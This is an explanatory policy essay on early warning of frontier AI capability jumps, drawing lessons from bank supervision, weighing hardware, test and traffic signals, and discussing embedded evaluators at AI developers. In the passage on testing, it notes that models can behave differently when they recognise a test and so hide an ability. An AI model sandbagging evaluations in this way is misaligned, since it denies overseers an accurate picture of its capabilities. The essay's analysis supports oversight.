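To find sources that are more nearly independent, the official can ask what would make each one wrong.

| Source | Likely cause of a false alarm | Shares its mistakes with |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, chip orders, power contracts | The hardware serves customers, or the project slips | Each other, almost completely |
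| Provider's chip-hours and power readings | The training run fails or uses its compute badly | Hardware records, in part |
| Developer's own test scores | The model saw the test questions in training | Outside tests that use the same questions |
| Outside testers' results | The test is a poor guide to real work | The developer's scores, in part |
| Customer traffic | A price cut or a new product | Few of the others, but it comes after release |

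A hardware signal is therefore best combined with a test score and worst combined with another hardware signal. The BIS does something similar when it combines debt with property prices. Household debt and total credit would be a weaker pair. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household debt was about as informative as the usual measures of total credit in recent data, but household debt is part of total credit, so alarms from the two partly reflect the same borrowing.

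A supervisor can also miss a build-up of debt by watching too narrow a source. According to CFO, lending by British banks showed no large build-up before the 2008 crisis, but total credit did, because lenders outside the banks had funded the boom. An AI regulator who read only the developers' own accounts could similarly miss much of the debt, because special purpose companies hold it.

### From a question to a restriction

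How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the official wants to do with it. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crisis*, argue that analysts should judge an indicator by the decision the policymaker faces, including whether it fires early enough and gives a stable signal. The basic rule is that a step is worth taking when:

chance of a jump > C ÷ (C + B)

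C is the net loss from taking the step if there is no jump, and B is the net gain if there is one. If B is three times C, the step is justified only when the chance of a jump is above 25%. The ratios below are illustrative. The last row assumes a test that catches 95% of jumps and gives a false positive in 5% of other cases, so a positive result multiplies the odds of a jump by 19.

| Step | Cost if the alarm is false | B ÷ C | Chance needed | Evidence that would be enough |
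|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the developer | Some staff time | 10 | 9% | None beyond the base rate of 10% |
| Demand records | Days of work, some risk of leaks | 3 | 25% | One alarm (31%) |
| Evaluate the model | Weeks of expert time, perhaps a delay | 1 | 50% | Two independent alarms (64%) |
| Restrict training, use or release | Lost revenue and research, customers cut off | 1/9 | 90% | Two independent alarms and a positive test (97%) |

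The regulator should ask every leading developer for news every quarter without waiting for an alarm, because even an ordinary quarter justifies a question. But even three independent alarms (88%) would not justify a restriction. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, every customer lost access, which gives an idea of how disruptive a restriction can be.

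The decision to restrict a developer should depend on the probability of a specific danger rather than the probability of a jump, because most jumps aren't dangerous. Nobody needs protection from a model that suddenly improves at mathematics, for example. If a restriction gained 100 times what it cost, the rule would require one at a probability of only 1%, and an official who applied that threshold to jumps would have to restrict every developer in every quarter. Testers can usually estimate the probability of a specific danger at much lower cost before the regulator bans anything.

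Time is the more serious problem. Suppose a developer gets one week to answer a question and two weeks to hand over records, and testers then need three weeks. That adds up to 42 days, the same as the time between the start of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement. A regulator would have had to detect the change and send its question on the first day of internal use to finish by the announcement. To finish in time, a regulator must arrange access for testers in advance, and may have to ask for a short delay while they work.

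### Who could ask?

These steps require officials with the authority to see unpublished records and decide how to respond. Wills calls this supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, and he takes the approach largely from banking. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would then receive regular reports, request more when something worried them, observe internal meetings and interview staff at any level. They could start with informal advice, then delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

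Wills points out that supervisors could learn about capability gains that a developer has noticed but not announced. This is the main advantage for early warning, because the developer's own test scores were the best evidence in most of the past cases. He also argues that officials need to learn before they commit themselves, because rigid rules would soon become outdated and many of the worst risks are still speculative. A company that is open with its supervisors can expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

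Wills warns that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or defer to an industry that pays far better, that companies can't be sure what officials will demand, and that the list of subjects to supervise tends to grow. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials such discretion, and supervision could work.

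A more demanding version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer a permanent team of officials who monitor it all the time, not only before a release. The largest American banks already have such teams, which Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* describes. Advocates of doing the same for AI argue that serious risks can arise at any point in development and that there are few enough frontier developers to make the teams affordable. A team that knew a company's habits should also raise fewer false alarms. If the false alarm rate in the example fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of a jump after one alarm would rise from 31% to 47%. But people who work with a company every day tend to adopt its point of view. Bank supervisors try to limit this by moving staff between banks and making them wait before they take a job with one.

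### The developers' own version

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something similar without a law requiring it. Evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's, and publish what they found.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can black out information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest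 banks. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need its approval to publish.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of what Sam Altman promised on 12 September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one critic said that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the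 relationships.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This matters for early warning because a supervisor would want evidence such as an engineer's remark that the new model is far better than the last, and would want it quickly.

The OpenAI assessments also concentrate on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, and are not meant to measure capability gains. But METR's staff may well notice a gain, because they will examine saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the type of training that cloud records are worst at revealing.

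Embedded evaluators have information and can publish, but they have no authority to delay a release, and the company chooses them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed this. The scheme is useful practice for official supervision, though a regulator couldn't rely on it in a dispute.

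### Supervisors who knew and waited

Giving supervisors the authority to act may not be enough. Tarullo, a professor at Harvard Law School, studied the three American banks that failed in spring 2023 and found that supervisors had repeatedly underestimated the dangers and been slow to act on the problems they did identify.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, its accounts showed equity of $15 billion, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion. SVB still met the capital rules, because all but the largest banks could leave such losses out of their capital until they sold the bonds.

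Supervisors had access to most of this. Tarullo writes that they focused on SVB's process for managing liquidity (its ability to pay out cash) and hardly looked at how much liquidity it had. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a liquidity requirement, and supervisors took no action, perhaps because they accepted management's argument that the shortfall wasn't "real". When SVB's own risk models gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and again supervisors didn't respond quickly. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

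Tarullo cautions that outsiders hear about supervision mainly when it fails, and that any decision looks worse once people know the outcome. Broader studies suggest that supervision has made banks safer on the whole. It is also unclear how much the officials who dealt with SVB, or the superiors who reviewed their recommendations, were to blame for the delays. Still, these were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets.

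Bank regulation is a close comparison for AI regulation because both rely on proxies. Regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so they set capital rules, much as AI laws set FLOP thresholds. Tarullo sees the supervisor's job as noticing when a bank obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. The AI equivalent would be a developer that stays below the compute threshold while its test scores rise sharply. An AI supervisor could also repeat the mistake supervisors made with SVB by checking that a developer has a good safety procedure without asking what its newest model can do.

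Politics makes delay more likely. Tarullo argues that in good times hardly anyone sees a benefit from strict supervision, while borrowers and banks notice at once when credit is harder to get. An official who wanted to slow a leading AI developer during an investment boom would face the same resistance.

One partial remedy is what EU law calls "guided discretion". Kalatie, Laakkonen and Tölö (2015) explain that national authorities must base decisions about an extra capital buffer for banks on indicators chosen in advance, but may depart from them because they are uncertain. An AI regulator could adopt the principle and add deadlines. After an amber alert, staff would have to question the developer within a week. After a red one, they would have to start an evaluation or send their superiors a written reason for not doing so. This wouldn't make staff less afraid to act, but it would create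 a record of who decided not to act and when.

### Why not just test the models?

If test scores are the best evidence, a regulator might skip monitoring chip orders and power readings and evaluate the models directly. Even with no earlier alarm, the chance that capability has jumped rises from 10% to 68% after a positive result on the test assumed above, slightly higher than after two independent alarms.

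But real tests may not be that good. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, who says it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the specific settings of the test. A Stanford researcher adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model could hide an ability.

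Tests also have to happen at the right time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A compute provider's log can help with timing by showing when a large run ended. If the log also shows a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in spring, and the developer has offered testers no model of that scale by autumn, the testers have good reason to ask why.

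A supervisor should base any decision to restrict a model mainly on direct evaluation. Compute, cloud and API usage data mostly help the supervisor decide when to test and check that the developer has presented its strongest model.

### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a different objection to compute thresholds. They think the law should cover developers rather than individual models and suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year.

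They argue that lawyers would have to decide whether training compute includes failed runs, abandoned experiments and the generation of synthetic data, and that companies could exploit the answers to stay just below the line. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Some risks don't come from any single model, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret, or a group of small models that together do what one large model could. Companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update a trigger based on the company less often, and setting it high would spare start-ups.

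Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a $1 billion spending trigger would have covered the company when o1 came out, regardless of o1's FLOP count. However, a spending trigger could miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending rule identifies which companies to supervise but not when to look at them, because a developer above $1 billion stays above it every quarter. A regulator could use spending to decide whom to supervise and the changing signals to decide when to ask harder questions. A mistake in the compute threshold would then matter less, because an official could question a covered developer about a small model as easily as a large one.

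### When companies manage to the measure

Any published threshold gives companies a reason to avoid crossing it. Silicon Valley Bank adjusted its models' assumptions until the results looked better. A developer could split a training run between providers, say that a training cluster is used to serve customers, or move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning because the regulator counts only pre-training. Each would lower the signal's true hit rate, but the regulator wouldn't notice because its estimate comes from data collected before companies had a reason to cheat.

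A supervisor has some defence because its staff can ask for records that the rules don't list. They could also rotate the records they examine most closely and keep the exact alarm levels confidential. But with this secrecy, companies would find it harder to know what to expect, and the public couldn't tell whether officials had ignored their own alarms.

*Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes another distortion in the figures, which one economist called an "impossibility theorem": if a government acts on a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning is counted as a false alarm. An AI regulator can mostly avoid this by defining the event to be predicted as a rise in test scores rather than as harm. Better safeguards or a delayed release may prevent the harm, but tests will still measure the model's abilities. The problem remains if the regulator stops a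 training run, because nobody will know what the model would have scored.

### Guarding the file and finding the people

A supervisor who combined all these sources would have a file showing when each frontier run began, where the hardware was and how well the latest model performed. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that file, and Wills warns that access to companies' secrets makes supervisors a target for hackers. Developers are nervous even about evaluators they chose themselves. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder for a supervisor to compare developers and so learn what an ordinary quarter looks like.

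The supervisor doesn't need to store most of the raw records. Each authority could report that its signal had fired, but it would need to name the developer, the site and the date. Otherwise, the supervisor couldn't tell when a chip alarm and a power alarm were duplicates from the same building. Officials could read anything more sensitive, such as test transcripts or training logs, at the company's offices and leave it there.

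Qualified staff may be harder to find than data. Apollo needs six people for four months to study one set of questions at one company. A permanent team of that size for each of six developers would take 36 specialists, and the developers would want to hire the same people. Wills accepts that governments often won't match private salaries and hopes that real decision-making power will attract good people. Banking is not an encouraging example, since Tarullo cites an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30%. He thinks AI may be the best hope of making up for supervisors' limited expertise. If supervisors of AI developers took that advice, they might end up using a developer's own model to read the developer's records, and would need some way to check the model's work.
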